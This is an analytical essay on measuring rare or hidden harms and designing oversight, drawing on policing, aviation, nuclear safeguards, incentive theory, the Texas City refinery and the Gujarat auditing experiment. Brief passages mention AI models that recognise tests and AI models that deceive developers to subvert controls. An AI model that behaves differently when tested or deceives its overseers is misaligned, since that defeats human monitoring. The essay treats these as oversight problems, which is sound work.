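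Like a peacetime general, an overseer of rare or hidden harms can usually see the work but not its outcome, and so tends to judge the work. Wilson (1993), in *The Problem of Defining Agency Success*, notes that proxies for police success are almost always measures of process, such as response times and arrest rates, which may have no relationship to crime or public order. Visible mistakes also count for more than results that cannot be seen. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Wilson on bureaucracy belated review* (2013), Wilson observes that police chiefs rarely lose their jobs over rising crime, but can easily lose them if someone argues persuasively that officers beat a prisoner.

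Judging the work makes sense only if the overseer knows which work produces the result. Ouchi (1979), in *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms*, makes this the main condition for controlling behaviour. In a tin-can factory, managers understand the process well enough to know that the cans are sound by watching the machines, without inspecting the cans. In a fashion boutique, nobody can write rules for choosing dresses that will sell, but the owner can measure each buyer's sales and markdowns, so controlling results works better.

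The Apollo moon programme could have controlled either behaviour or results, because its engineers could specify every step and everyone would know whether the capsule came back. Ouchi argues that it had to control behaviour, with hundreds of ground controllers watching every step, because even one failure would have been unacceptable. The same argument applies to preventing other catastrophes if the people in charge understand the steps as well as the Apollo engineers did.

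Neither method works in a company's research laboratory, because no set of rules produces discoveries and it may take fifty years for anyone to appreciate one. Ouchi (1980), in *Markets, Bureaucracies, and Clans*, proposes selecting people carefully, after long training that has given them the right values, and then relying on those values. He calls this "clan" control and considers it efficient when performance is hard to judge and people's goals largely agree.

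Regulators often can't count on that agreement, since many of them exist because a company's interests differ from the public's. They have some control over selection, for example by licensing pilots and nuclear reactor operators. But as Ouchi warned in the earlier paper, a clan evaluates its members slowly and can go far off course before anyone corrects it. An overseer who relies on good people therefore still needs a way to find out about hidden events.

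### When reports rise and events fall

The number of events in a record depends on how many happened and how likely people were to notice and record each one. On average,

recorded events = true events × detection probability

A company can record more near misses even as fewer occur, if it gets better at detecting them. Suppose it records 10 near misses in one year and 18 in the next, after a simpler reporting form raises the probability of detecting each one from 20 to 45 per cent. The estimated number of near misses then falls by 20 per cent, from 10/0.20 = 50 to 18/0.45 = 40, although the number recorded rises by 80 per cent.

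The estimated fall of 10 near misses is uncertain because the counts are small. Even if the overseer knew both detection probabilities exactly, chance would typically shift the estimate by about 16. The overseer therefore can't be confident that near misses fell, but the extra reports alone are not evidence of greater danger. If the overseer knew only that detection in the second year was between 30 and 60 per cent, the 18 reports could reflect anywhere from 30 to 60 near misses.

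A steady count of reported errors can also hide a growing problem. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) argues that many important failures of AI systems look like normal operation, build up over time and weaken people's ability to catch mistakes. For instance, people may come to rely too much on a system that is usually right, and severe failures may be too rare to correct this. If the system's errors rise from 100 to 200 a year while the share that users notice and report falls from 30 to 15 per cent, there will be 30 reports in both years. The paper offers a framework and doesn't estimate how common such failures are, so it gives a reason to measure the share of errors that users catch but no evidence that this share is falling.

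The count also depends on how an event is defined. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions in use for AI. The European Union's AI Act defines a serious incident mainly by harm that has occurred, whereas the AI Incident Database, a public collection, also accepts near harms. California's SB 53 covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to subvert controls, even if nobody is hurt. A near miss may therefore appear in one record but not qualify for another. There is also no agreement on whether a recurring failure counts as one incident or many, so a company could turn 18 incidents into one by changing how it counts.

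Targets for reports make this worse. Suppose a regulator had told the company in the example to cut its reports by a fifth, from 10 to 8. The company could do this by preventing a fifth of its near misses, or by letting its detection probability fall from 20 to 16 per cent. The second way takes less effort and requires no lying, since a longer form or an irritable manager will discourage reports. But if the company prevented a fifth of its near misses and also made reporting easier, as in the example, it would exceed the target by ten reports and appear to have failed, because a larger share of its near misses would be reported.

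A target for more reports is no better, because staff can meet it by reporting trivia. American aviation instead protects the people who report. Since 1976, pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to send confidential reports to NASA, the space agency, which does not regulate them. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the people involved report promptly. These protections encourage reporting, but the share of near misses that people report is unknown, so the number of reports can't serve as an accident rate. For AI, Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for reporting near misses.

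### Planting cases to find

An overseer can measure detection directly by planting test cases and counting how many of them inspectors find. Airports do this with software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real luggage. When a screener presses a button to report a weapon, the software shows whether the picture was a test. If screeners find 150 of 200 planted weapons, their estimated detection probability is 75 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from about 69 to 81. If they also found 6 real weapons in the same period, the best estimate is that passengers tried to bring 8 through.

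This estimate assumes that real weapons are as easy to find as planted ones. A passenger hiding a weapon may take it apart or put it behind something dense, which the test's designers may not have anticipated. The test also measures only whether the screener spots a weapon in a picture. In 2015, American news organisations reported that undercover investigators had carried fake weapons and explosives through airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts, which implies a detection probability of about 4 per cent. Those attempts tested the whole checkpoint, including the scanners and body searches, against people who were trying to get through.

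Planting more cases gives a more precise estimate of the detection rate, but it may also make screeners more alert, because people tend to miss rare objects when they get used to finding nothing. In a 2005 laboratory experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, volunteers missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. The added alertness is a benefit if the airport plants cases all the time. If it plants them only during an annual assessment, the result will overstate detection for the rest of the year.

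The people or AI models being tested must also be unable to tell a planted case from a real one, and some AI models now recognise tests. A realistic test works even if no real case has ever occurred, so it suits outcomes that are both rare and hidden.

### Comparing two lists

When two sources record the same kind of event, their overlap shows how many events each missed. Biologists use this method to estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking the fish in one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

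Suppose a hospital has 30 medication errors in its staff reports and 24 in a separate review of patients' notes, and 12 errors are in both. The staff reports contain half of the errors that the review found. If they also contain half of all errors, the total is

30 × 24 / 12 = 60

The two lists together contain 30 + 24 − 12 = 42 different errors, which leaves 18 of the estimated 60 in neither. The estimated detection probability is 50 per cent (30/60) for the staff reports and 40 per cent (24/60) for the review. With numbers this small, chance would typically shift the estimated total by about 8.

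The method requires the sources to be independent, meaning that being in one list makes an error no more or less likely to be in the other. This condition often fails because both sources tend to pick up the same conspicuous events. Suppose there were 100 errors, and 40 were so minor that they had no chance of appearing in either list. The other 60 could still produce the same counts of 30, 24 and 12, giving an estimate of 60, and there would be no way to tell from the two lists that this was too low.

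If staff helped select the notes for review, they might choose patients whose errors they had already reported. An overlap of 20 instead of 12 would lower the estimated total to 36, which would be too low. The estimate is too high when one source tends to pick up what the other leaves out. If nurses told the reviewers mainly about errors that their managers had refused to report, the overlap might fall to 6, and the estimate would rise to 120. Failing to recognise that two entries describe the same error also inflates the estimate.

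A third source would let the hospital check for some kinds of dependence, but not for events that all three miss. It helps if the sources work in different ways, as police records and surveys of crime victims do. Public collections of AI incidents would make a poor pair because they draw heavily on the same news stories, so their overlap would be large and the estimated total would be too low.

AI companies could use their own records to better estimate how many incidents go undetected. Sidhu and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by Yan and colleagues of incidents in generative-AI cloud services, which found that people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of the incidents. The monitors therefore missed a large share of the incidents, but this percentage doesn't show how many were missed by both people and monitors. To estimate that number, a company would have to record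 separately whether a monitor flagged each incident and whether a person noticed it, even when one had already detected it.

### Nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear plants to check that governments are not secretly diverting material to weapons. It sets goals for how likely its inspectors should be to detect a diversion, and how soon. A yearly count of detected diversions would not show how well inspections work, because it would almost always be zero, whether governments were behaving well or inspectors were missing every diversion.

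The goals start from a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb, which is 8 kg for plutonium. The time allowed for detection depends on how quickly a government could turn the material into a weapon. It is one month for separated plutonium, three months for plutonium still in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium, which needs much more processing. For the most sensitive material, inspectors have typically planned for a 90 per cent chance of detecting the loss of a significant quantity.

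A small example shows how they can plan for this without any past diversions. Suppose a store holds 100 sealed cans, each with 1 kg of plutonium, and the government empties 8 of them. If inspectors open *n* cans at random, the chance that all of them are full is approximately

(1 − n/100)^8

Opening 25 cans gives the inspectors roughly the required 90 per cent chance of finding at least one empty can. To meet the one-month goal, they would have to repeat the check every month or rely on seals and cameras between visits.

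The government might instead take 80 g from every can. Inspectors who only checked for empty cans would find nothing, however many they opened, but weighing a few cans precisely would reveal the loss. An inspection plan therefore needs to combine quick checks of many items with precise measurements of a few. In general, when someone is hiding the outcome, the overseer should calculate the probability of detecting the method most likely to succeed, because a clever opponent will choose it.

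Measurement errors limit what inspectors can achieve. If a plant processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent, the uncertainty in its annual accounts is 80 kg, ten times the significant quantity. Inspectors can't meet the goal using the annual accounts alone, so they also have to use cameras, seals and more frequent measurements.

The most serious failure was in Iraq, which had declared some nuclear facilities and accepted inspections there. After the Gulf War in 1991, inspectors discovered a large weapons programme that Iraq had never declared. A 90 per cent chance of detecting a diversion at declared sites did not help inspectors find undeclared ones. The IAEA later asked governments for more information and wider access, and began taking environmental samples that can reveal traces of undeclared work. An overseer who adopts goals of this kind should therefore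 state which routes to the outcome those goals cover, and look separately for routes that nobody has listed.

### When to pay for new data

Customs seizures alone can't show whether smuggling has risen or fallen, even though they easily pass the usual test of data availability. When an outcome is hidden, the test should also require an estimate of the probability of detection, and a new estimate whenever the methods of detection or concealment change.

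Many existing figures fail this stricter test because they were collected for another purpose. Wilson gives the example of a good inner-city high school that sends few pupils to Princeton but helps many get jobs at companies such as Lockheed. University places are easy to count, but no routine system records the jobs, which may come a year or two after graduation. An overseer who used only existing data would underrate the school.

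The alternative is to create data. Wilson thought the search for better police measures was "doomed to failure" while it relied on figures for a whole city or even a precinct. He proposed that police measure conditions in individual neighbourhoods before and after they tried something. They could pay a resident to count drug dealers and people sleeping rough at set times, track calls from a troublesome address, and telephone a random sample of residents. Wilson said the evidence suggested that much less than all of the crime would simply move to the next neighbourhood when police acted.

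Random checks are another way to create data. The US Internal Revenue Service audits a random sample of tax returns to estimate how much tax people evade, because the returns it normally selects for audit are not typical. It then raises the estimate to allow for income that the auditors failed to find. Random checks work only if the outcome is common enough to appear in the sample. If one lorry in a million carries nuclear material, customs officers will learn more from planted cases.

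New data is worth buying when

chance that it improves a decision × benefit of the better decision > cost of the data

Suppose customs officers have been finding less contraband at a port, and the authority plans to leave its staffing unchanged. It could search 2,000 random lorries for $400,000. It thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the search would correctly reveal an increase in smuggling, in which case it would send more officers and prevent a net $5 million of harm. The search is worth 0.2 × $5 million = $1 million, so the authority should pay for it. The search would be worth more than its cost at any chance above 8 per cent. But if the authority would leave its staffing unchanged whatever the search found, the data would be worth nothing for this decision.

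The chance in the formula depends on the size of the study. If half a per cent of lorries normally carry contraband, officers who thoroughly search 2,000 lorries chosen at random should find about 10 carrying it. They would probably notice if smuggling doubled and they found 20, but not if it rose by a quarter.

For catastrophes, the benefit is so large that the formula can seem to justify almost any study. The overseer should therefore write down in advance which result would change the decision, what the new decision would be, and how likely the study is to produce that result if the danger is real. If nobody can name such a result, even a cheap study is a waste of money. If several studies could change the decision, the overseer should prefer the one with the largest expected benefit after costs. That may well be a test of detection rather than a larger version of the existing count.

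Monitoring has drawbacks besides its price. Sidhu and colleagues point out that logs of how people use AI systems raise privacy concerns, and that automated monitors can produce more alerts than staff have time to check. These problems may justify keeping detailed logs for only a random sample of uses, or deleting them after a fixed period. But the overseer has to decide this before anything goes wrong, because investigators can't reconstruct an AI agent's actions from logs that nobody kept.

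## Should an organisation be judged only on what it controls?

An overseer who knows how many leaks a refinery had must still decide whether to hold anyone responsible for them. The manager may have maintained every pump and still had many leaks that year because the crude oil was unusually corrosive. Accountants have a rule for such cases, called the controllability principle. *Application of the controllability principle and managerial performance* (Fischer, Burkert and Schäffer, 2011) defines it as evaluating managers only on elements under their control.

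One reason for the rule is fairness, since the manager did not choose the oil. Another is motivation, because people have little reason to try harder if their efforts hardly change the figure. A third is the cost of risk, because most people dislike uncertain pay, and a company that ties a bonus to luck has to offer more money on average to keep the same manager. In the standard economic model, which the economist Bengt Holmström explained in his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), this extra cost rises with the square of the bonus rate, so doubling the bonus for each leak avoided quadruples the extra cost.

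The evidence for these reasons is weaker than their plausibility suggests. If risk were the main concern, employers would tie pay less closely to results in jobs where results are more uncertain. *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* (2002) finds no convincing evidence that they do, and reports the opposite pattern in a range of occupations. On motivation, Karl Schuhmacher and colleagues surveyed 432 managers and argue that less controllable measures can also have positive effects (Goizueta Business School, *Managers’ performance measures and their work behavior*).

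The word "control" is also ambiguous. *Noncontrollable Costs and Responsibility Accounting* (1985) quotes Baiman, a reviewer of the field, as noting that people usually take the rule to mean evaluating someone only on outcomes that he affects. This weaker version is the only practical one, because hardly any manager fully controls anything that matters. It would let an overseer use the refinery's leak count, which depends on maintenance as well as on the oil. But it would still exclude figures that the manager can't affect, such as leaks at other companies' refineries.

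### Using other companies' results

Comparison with those other refineries can show how much of the increase was due to the oil. Suppose that good maintenance prevents 20 leaks a year (all figures here are invented). The quality of the oil, which is the same for every refinery, typically shifts a refinery's count by 15, and local luck shifts it by 10. Together they shift it by about 18, the square root of 15² + 10², so one year's count barely distinguishes a careful manager from a careless one. If the overseer subtracts the average change at a hundred similar refineries, only the local luck remains, and the effect of good maintenance is twice as large as the typical effect of that luck. The overseer then needs less than a third as many years of data to reach the same confidence.

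Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, worked out when an extra figure like this is worth using. In his model, one person works for another, who sees the result but not the effort. Let e be the effort, x the result and y the extra figure. Then y is useless if

f(x, y | e) = g(x | e) × h(y | x)

The left side is the probability of seeing the result x and the extra figure y together, given the effort. On the right, g is the probability of x given the effort, and h is the probability of y given x. Effort does not appear in h, so anyone who already knows x learns nothing more about effort from y. If the equation fails, y has some value, however noisy it is. This is the informativeness principle, and it doesn't require the person to have any influence over y.

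Holmström gives the example of a repairman whose pay depends on how long a machine runs, although some of its parts are outside his control. If the employer can find out which part failed, the repairman should earn more when that part was outside his control than when he was supposed to maintain it.

Antle and Demski (1988), in *The Controllability Principle in Responsibility Accounting*, reconciled the two principles by redefining control in terms of information. On their account, a manager controls a figure if her effort changes its probability given what the overseer already knows. A refinery manager's effort doesn't affect leaks at other refineries. But suppose the overseer knows that her refinery had an unusually high count. If she worked hard, the oil was probably bad and other refineries probably had more leaks too. If she neglected the pumps, the other refineries probably had a normal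 year. The number of leaks to expect elsewhere, given her own count, therefore depends on her effort, and in this conditional sense she "controls" the industry's figures.

The same reasoning can exclude figures that seem relevant. Holmström considers insurance where a customer's precautions affect whether an accident happens but not how much damage it does. The customer should then pay a fixed amount after any accident, because the size of the damage gives no further evidence about the precautions. Similarly, if a refinery's staff can prevent fires but can't affect how far they spread, an overseer should judge them by the number of fires. If the staff also fight the fires, the damage is evidence of how well they do so, and the overseer should consider it too.

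According to *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach*, economists regard the principle as one of the few general results in this field. However, Holmström's proof assumes that the extra figure costs nothing to collect, and it doesn't show how much the figure is worth. *A teaching note on the controllability "Principle" and performance measurement* adds that measuring an intermediate task, such as preparing parts for assembly, may be unnecessary if there is a reasonably good measure of the finished product's quality. Holmström's lecture also warns that employees may stop cooperating if their employer compares them with each other. For example, a refinery that gains when its competitors have more leaks has a reason not to warn them about a faulty valve, although such warnings are among the most useful information an industry has.

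Comparing companies also doesn't make the accident count much more useful. It removes only influences that many companies share, and whether one plant explodes this year depends largely on its own luck, so a bonus for a clean year would still mostly reward luck. An accident is stronger evidence than a clean year, but an overseer can't wait for one. It therefore needs the intermediate measures that the teaching note finds unnecessary for a finished product.

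### What happens to the work that nobody measures

Intermediate measures usually cover only part of the work. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, analysed what happens when an employer pays for that part. In one of their examples, a factory worker who is paid for each item may produce more but abuse the machine they are also meant to look after. In another, teachers who are paid according to test scores may teach to the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and spoken communication.

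In their main model, the burden on the worker depends only on total effort across all tasks, so a worker who earns more from one task will move all their effort to it. To keep the worker doing two tasks, the employer has to reward both equally at the margin. If nobody can measure the second task at all, the best reward for the first is zero, even if the employer can measure the first task perfectly.

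A fixed wage works in this model only if people will do some work without a bonus, as most employees will. Suppose a maintenance engineer on a fixed salary spends 20 hours a week on scheduled inspections and 20 hours looking for problems that aren't on any checklist. When the plant starts paying her for each inspection, she works 50 hours a week, all of them on inspections. Her effort and the indicator have both risen, but nobody is looking for the unlisted problems any more. At Davis-Besse, those problems included the source of the boric acid.

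An employer can therefore encourage a hard-to-measure task in two ways. It can reward performance on whatever poor measure of the task exists, or it can pay less for competing tasks, so that people lose less by spending time on the hard-to-measure one. *Misaligned Agents* (2026) argues that raising the reward on the poor measure is no solution, because it makes gaming worse.

Employers can also change how they divide tasks into jobs. Holmström and Milgrom find that it is best to group tasks by how easy they are to measure, and to give strong incentives only to the person with the measurable ones. A refinery could pay its production staff for output and put its inspectors on fixed salaries. But this won't work for decisions that involve both production and inspection, such as whether to run a worn pump for another week.

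Another option is to choose people who already care about the neglected task. *The Value of Non-Value Maximizing Managers* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet, 2026) shows that investors may do better with a manager who cares more than they do about a badly measured goal. They can then reward profit strongly without the manager neglecting the badly measured one. The result is theoretical and requires investors to know what a candidate really cares about, as Ouchi's "clan" control also does.

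### How much a misaligned measure loses

The economist George Baker developed a way to calculate the loss from rewarding the wrong thing. His *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002) describes a performance measure by its distortion, which is how far the mix of work it rewards differs from the mix that creates value, and its risk, which is how much it varies for reasons other than effort.

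Take a manager with two tasks, and ignore risk for now. If she puts effort e₁ into the first and e₂ into the second, then

value = e₁ + e₂

cost to the manager = ½(e₁² + e₂²)

The surplus is the value minus the cost. It is largest when she puts one unit of effort into each task, which produces a value of 2 at a cost of 1 and leaves a surplus of 1.

Now suppose the employer can measure only e₁ and pays a bonus of b for each unit of it. The manager increases e₁ until another unit would cost her more than b, which happens at e₁ = b. The second task earns her nothing, so e₂ = 0. The surplus is then b − ½b². It is largest at b = 1, where it equals ½, which is half of the available surplus.

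If we draw value as an arrow that goes one step along each of the e₁ and e₂ axes, and the measure as an arrow along the e₁ axis alone, the angle between them is 45 degrees. For any measure of this kind, the best bonus achieves a share of the surplus equal to the squared cosine of that angle, which here is cos² 45° = ½.

| What the measure counts | Angle to value | Best bonus per unit | Share of the surplus |
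|---|---|---|---|
| e₁ + e₂ | 0° | 1 | 100% |
| e₁ + ½e₂ | 18° | 1.2 | 90% |
| e₁ | 45° | 1 | 50% |
| e₁ − e₂ | 90° | 0 | 0% |

In the second row, a measure that gives the second task only half its proper weight still achieves 90 per cent. In the last row, work on the second task lowers the score, as when an inspector who stops to investigate a strange noise completes fewer inspections. It is best not to base any pay on that measure.

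Holmström's lecture describes a related case in which the measure counts both tasks. The first produces value, but the second is manipulation, meaning anything that raises the score without producing value. With the same costs, the angle is again 45 degrees and the best bonus achieves half the surplus, but that bonus is now ½. If the employer pays a bonus of 1, the manager does one unit of real work and one of manipulation. Together they cost her as much as the real work is worth, so there is no surplus.

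Holmström's example of this is the American bank Wells Fargo, which measured its branch managers' sales every day and rewarded them for selling more products. Some of them opened accounts their customers had not asked for. The accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million, and it paid $185 million in penalties.

### The bonuses at Texas City

BP's refinery at Texas City paid most of its workforce a bonus based on the refinery's overall performance. Hopkins gives the weights in *Thinking about process safety indicators*, citing the official investigation. Cutting costs determined 50 per cent of the bonus and safety only 10 per cent, measured by the number of recordable injuries. Senior managers had individual contracts, in which health, safety and the environment together typically counted for less than 20 per cent. Their safety measures were deaths, injuries that kept people off work, recordable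 injuries and vehicle accidents. Neither scheme measured process safety.

In multitask terms, the refinery paid most for the task that was easiest to measure, a little for another measurable task, and nothing for keeping flammable liquids inside the pipes. Cost-cutting also competes with maintenance for money and staff. The scheme fits the theory well, but one case can't show that different bonuses would have prevented the explosion.

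The refinery's reported injury rate fell to a very low level even though the financial incentive to avoid injuries was weak, which fits the theory less well. An individual worker could hardly affect the refinery's overall results, and safety made up only a tenth of the bonus. Hopkins suggests that a bonus also works as praise, and he thinks this matters most for senior executives, whose income from shares can far outweigh any safety bonus. Some of the fall may also have come from people reporting fewer of the injuries that occurred.

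### Gaming with and without dishonesty

Hopkins warns that once an indicator has consequences, people have a reason to manage the indicator itself. This is easiest with counts of activity, as with the shortened training course. Managers who earn a bonus for completing the repairs that safety auditors request can do each one less thoroughly, and may believe that a quick fix is good enough. Lowering the recorded rate of equipment failure without improving the equipment usually requires hiding failures, which many people who would accept a quick fix would refuse to do.

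The distinction is useful but not always clear, as English ambulance services show. In the early 2000s, the government expected them to reach 75 per cent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and it published star ratings that depended partly on this target. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) reports that recorded performance improved sharply. But in some services, the number of recorded responses spiked just below eight minutes and then dropped abruptly, whereas real journey times would tail off gradually. Official inspectors found that about a third of the services had "corrected" their response times.

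A late ambulance is a failure in use, the type of event that Hopkins considers hardest to manipulate without being dishonest. Changing a recorded response time from nine minutes to under eight is dishonest, so it fits his argument. But services also started the clock at different moments, such as when someone answered the call or when a vehicle was assigned. The share of emergency calls they classed as life-threatening ranged from fewer than 10 per cent in some services to more than 50 per cent in others. Staff could choose a convenient definition without lying. Failure counts therefore need definitions that leave little room for choice. Such a definition is easier to write for a valve, which either closes in a test or doesn't, than for an emergency.

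The targets may still have been worthwhile, because some of the improvement was probably real and faster ambulances save lives. But nobody could tell from the published percentages how much of it was real. In an earlier article in the *British Medical Journal*, Bevan and Hood proposed making assessment less predictable, like an exam where students must learn the whole syllabus because they don't know the questions. This reduces gaming but exposes the organisation to more risk, which was one of the original objections to using measures it can't control.

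Cases like these are often cited as examples of Goodhart's law, which comes from a 1975 paper on monetary policy by the British economist Charles Goodhart. The law holds that a statistical relationship observed in the past, such as one between recorded response times and patients' survival, will tend to break down once someone tries to use it for control. It doesn't imply that every target is useless. How quickly and how far the relationship weakens, which the law doesn't specify, depends on how easily people can change one quantity without the other.

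### Why rare outcomes make this harder

When outcomes are rare, an overseer may be able to count only activities, such as people trained or audits held. Managers have the most control over these measures because they decide how much of each activity to do, which also makes the measures the easiest to game. An overseer who chooses indicators mainly because managers can control them will therefore tend to choose the ones that are least safe to reward.

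Baker's two properties show why there is no easy way out. If the person dislikes risk, the share of the surplus that the best bonus can achieve becomes

cos²(angle) / (1 + k)

where k is larger for noisier measures and for people who dislike risk more. An accident count has almost no distortion but a great deal of noise. With an invented k of 9, it achieves 10 per cent of the surplus. A count of completed inspections has hardly any noise, and at an angle of 45 degrees it achieves 50 per cent.

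This seems to favour the inspections, but gaming increases the angle as people learn to complete inspections that find nothing. At 80 degrees, the share is only 3 per cent. If accidents were common, the overseer would notice that inspections had increased but accidents had not fallen. When accidents are rare, the angle can widen for years before anyone notices.

Companies still reward activity even where results are easier to observe. *AI in Incentive Plans* (Haggerty, 2026) reviewed the pay disclosures of about 2,500 American public companies and found 58 that included AI in executives' incentives. Most of these rewarded adopting AI, building skills or transforming the business, and few tied pay to AI's financial results. Haggerty points out that a bonus for deployment can reward rolling out tools that nobody meaningfully uses. One industrial company replaced an environmental, social and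 governance measure with one for AI adoption and use, weighted at about 5 per cent.

### Learning and pay

One precaution is to keep activity measures out of pay and use them only for learning. If a department falls behind on its inspections, Hopkins recommends first finding out why. It may be short of staff, and a penalty would then only encourage faster and worse inspections. People will also describe their problems more candidly if nobody loses a bonus as a result.

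The objection is that managers ignore indicators that have no consequences. BP counted the leaks at Texas City, but nobody's pay or reputation depended on the count as it rose. Hopkins concludes that safety indicators are worth developing only if they drive improvement, and that senior managers must be accountable for them. The Baker panel recommended tying a significant proportion of refinery managers' pay to process safety.

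Both sides are partly right, and they disagree less than they seem to, because consequences need not be automatic or financial. A board can require the refinery manager to explain any rise in leaks within a month, send its own engineer to check what has changed, and ask again at the next meeting. If praise and criticism matter as much as Hopkins thinks, this may be enough to get the manager's attention. It also gives the manager less reason to manipulate the count than a formula that attaches a sum of money to each leak.

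Pay can also depend on judgement. Hopkins describes a chief executive who writes safety objectives into the contracts of the managers who report to him and rates each manager on a four-step scale from "meets most" to "exceeds all". The objectives depend on what each manager can influence. A personnel manager, for example, can do little about gas leaks but can make sure that no safety-critical job stays vacant. The controllability principle is useful here because it helps to decide who should do what. But the ratings are only as good as the chief executive's judgement, and outsiders can't easily check them.

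If a board does want a formula for pay, failure rates from tests are a better choice than activity counts, but they should carry only modest weight. The board should keep the more detailed figures separate and say in advance that it won't use them for pay. This promise is hard to keep after a bad year, and staff who have seen a board break it will expect it to be broken again.

The board should also look at what else it rewards. The Texas City refinery could have added a measure of process safety to its bonus scheme, though this would have been difficult to define and police. It could also have reduced the scheme's 50 per cent weight on cutting costs, which would have weakened the incentive to postpone maintenance without requiring a new indicator.

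## Who should produce and check the figures?

At Texas City, the refinery's own staff recorded the injuries and leaks that others might have used to judge it. An overseer who wants independent figures needs someone else to produce them, or at least to check them. Companies often hire an outside auditor for this, but an auditor the company chooses and pays has a reason to please it. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested how much this matters.

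### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant in the study normally hired and paid a private audit firm, which visited in three seasons, measured pollutants in the plant's air and water, and reported to the state regulator. The rules looked strict, since audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

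Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit, but a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. Many auditors probably reported some measurements they had not taken.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers chose 233 at random to follow new rules in 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 kept the old ones. Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.

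In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at plants under the old rules, where auditors did not expect to be checked. For dust from boiler chimneys, auditors had reported 93 per cent of these plants as within the legal limit, and had put 73 per cent in the narrow range between three-quarters of the limit and the limit. The colleges found that 59 per cent were over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as legal.

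The new rules cut these false reports by about 80 per cent. Firms that audited plants under both sets of rules at the same time reported more violations where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come only from attracting more honest firms.

About six months after the last audits, pollution at the plants under the new rules was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the comparison group, with a 95 per cent interval from about 0.02 to 0.4. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference. The dirtiest plants made almost all the reductions, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

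This pattern probably arose because a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest audit. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's electricity in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where a reading was up to one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70 per cent of cases where it was over ten times the limit.

Duflo and colleagues could not separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements, because all three began together and the sample was too small to test each alone. They argue that the three measures depend on each other. Auditors could accept higher pay without doing better work if nobody checked it, and repeat measurements would do less good if plants could still choose a lenient auditor.

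The evidence on the accuracy bonus, which started a year later, is weaker. Auditors' reported readings at the plants under the new rules jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations just as the bonus began. But the researchers introduced it for all these auditors at once, so some other change at the same time may have caused the jump.

They tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. The results cover only two years in one state, and the colleges might eventually have started colluding with the auditors.

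### What an outsider misses

Outsiders know less about an organisation than its staff do, and they see it less often. If a factory's filter is broken for 30 days in a year, an auditor who visits on three random days that year has a 23 per cent chance of coming while it is broken, whereas the operators see the filter every day. In Gujarat, the plants also knew when the auditors would visit, so they could run their pollution controls on those days.

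An auditor can measure dust without knowing much about the factory, but needs longer to understand a bank's accounts. Where a client takes a long time to understand, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning the auditor for more than a year. They also cite research by Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein, who argue that auditors can't remain impartial once deeply involved in a client's interests. Assigning the auditor for a fixed term removes the fear of losing the client, but the auditor can still become loyal to it.

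A practical compromise is for the organisation to produce detailed figures and for an outsider to repeat a random sample of the measurements. If more than a few figures are false, a modest sample will probably include one. Nuclear inspectors rely on the same principle when they open a sample of plutonium cans. The outsider must also be able to recognise a false figure, which is harder when the quantity changes between measurements. Pollution varies from day to day, so the Gujarat researchers judged auditors on their average error over many readings.

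Repeating a measurement checks whether someone reported it honestly, but not whether it was the right thing to measure. The colleges used the same equipment and methods as the auditors, so a fault in the method could have misled both. An overseer also needs independence of content to guard against this.

### Ten indicators that count as two

Several indicators are more reliable than one only if their errors differ. Suppose an overseer estimates a risk by averaging *k* indicators. Each has an error with variance *v*, and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*. The error of the average then has a variance of

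v × (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

If the errors were unrelated, an average of *m* indicators would have an error variance of *v*/*m*. Setting these equal gives the effective number of indicators:

m = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With ten indicators and a correlation of 0.5, this is 10/5.5, or about 1.8.

| Indicators | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
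| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

The effective number of indicators cannot exceed 1/*r*, so at a correlation of 0.5 a thousand indicators count as fewer than two independent ones. Two indicators with a correlation of 0.1 provide as much information as ten with a correlation of 0.5.

The formula applies only to the indicators' errors. Good indicators also rise and fall together because they all follow the risk, and that agreement is harmless. An overseer who can't observe the risk can't tell from the figures alone whether the indicators agree because they follow the risk or because they share errors, and so has to ask where each figure came from and what assumptions it depends on.

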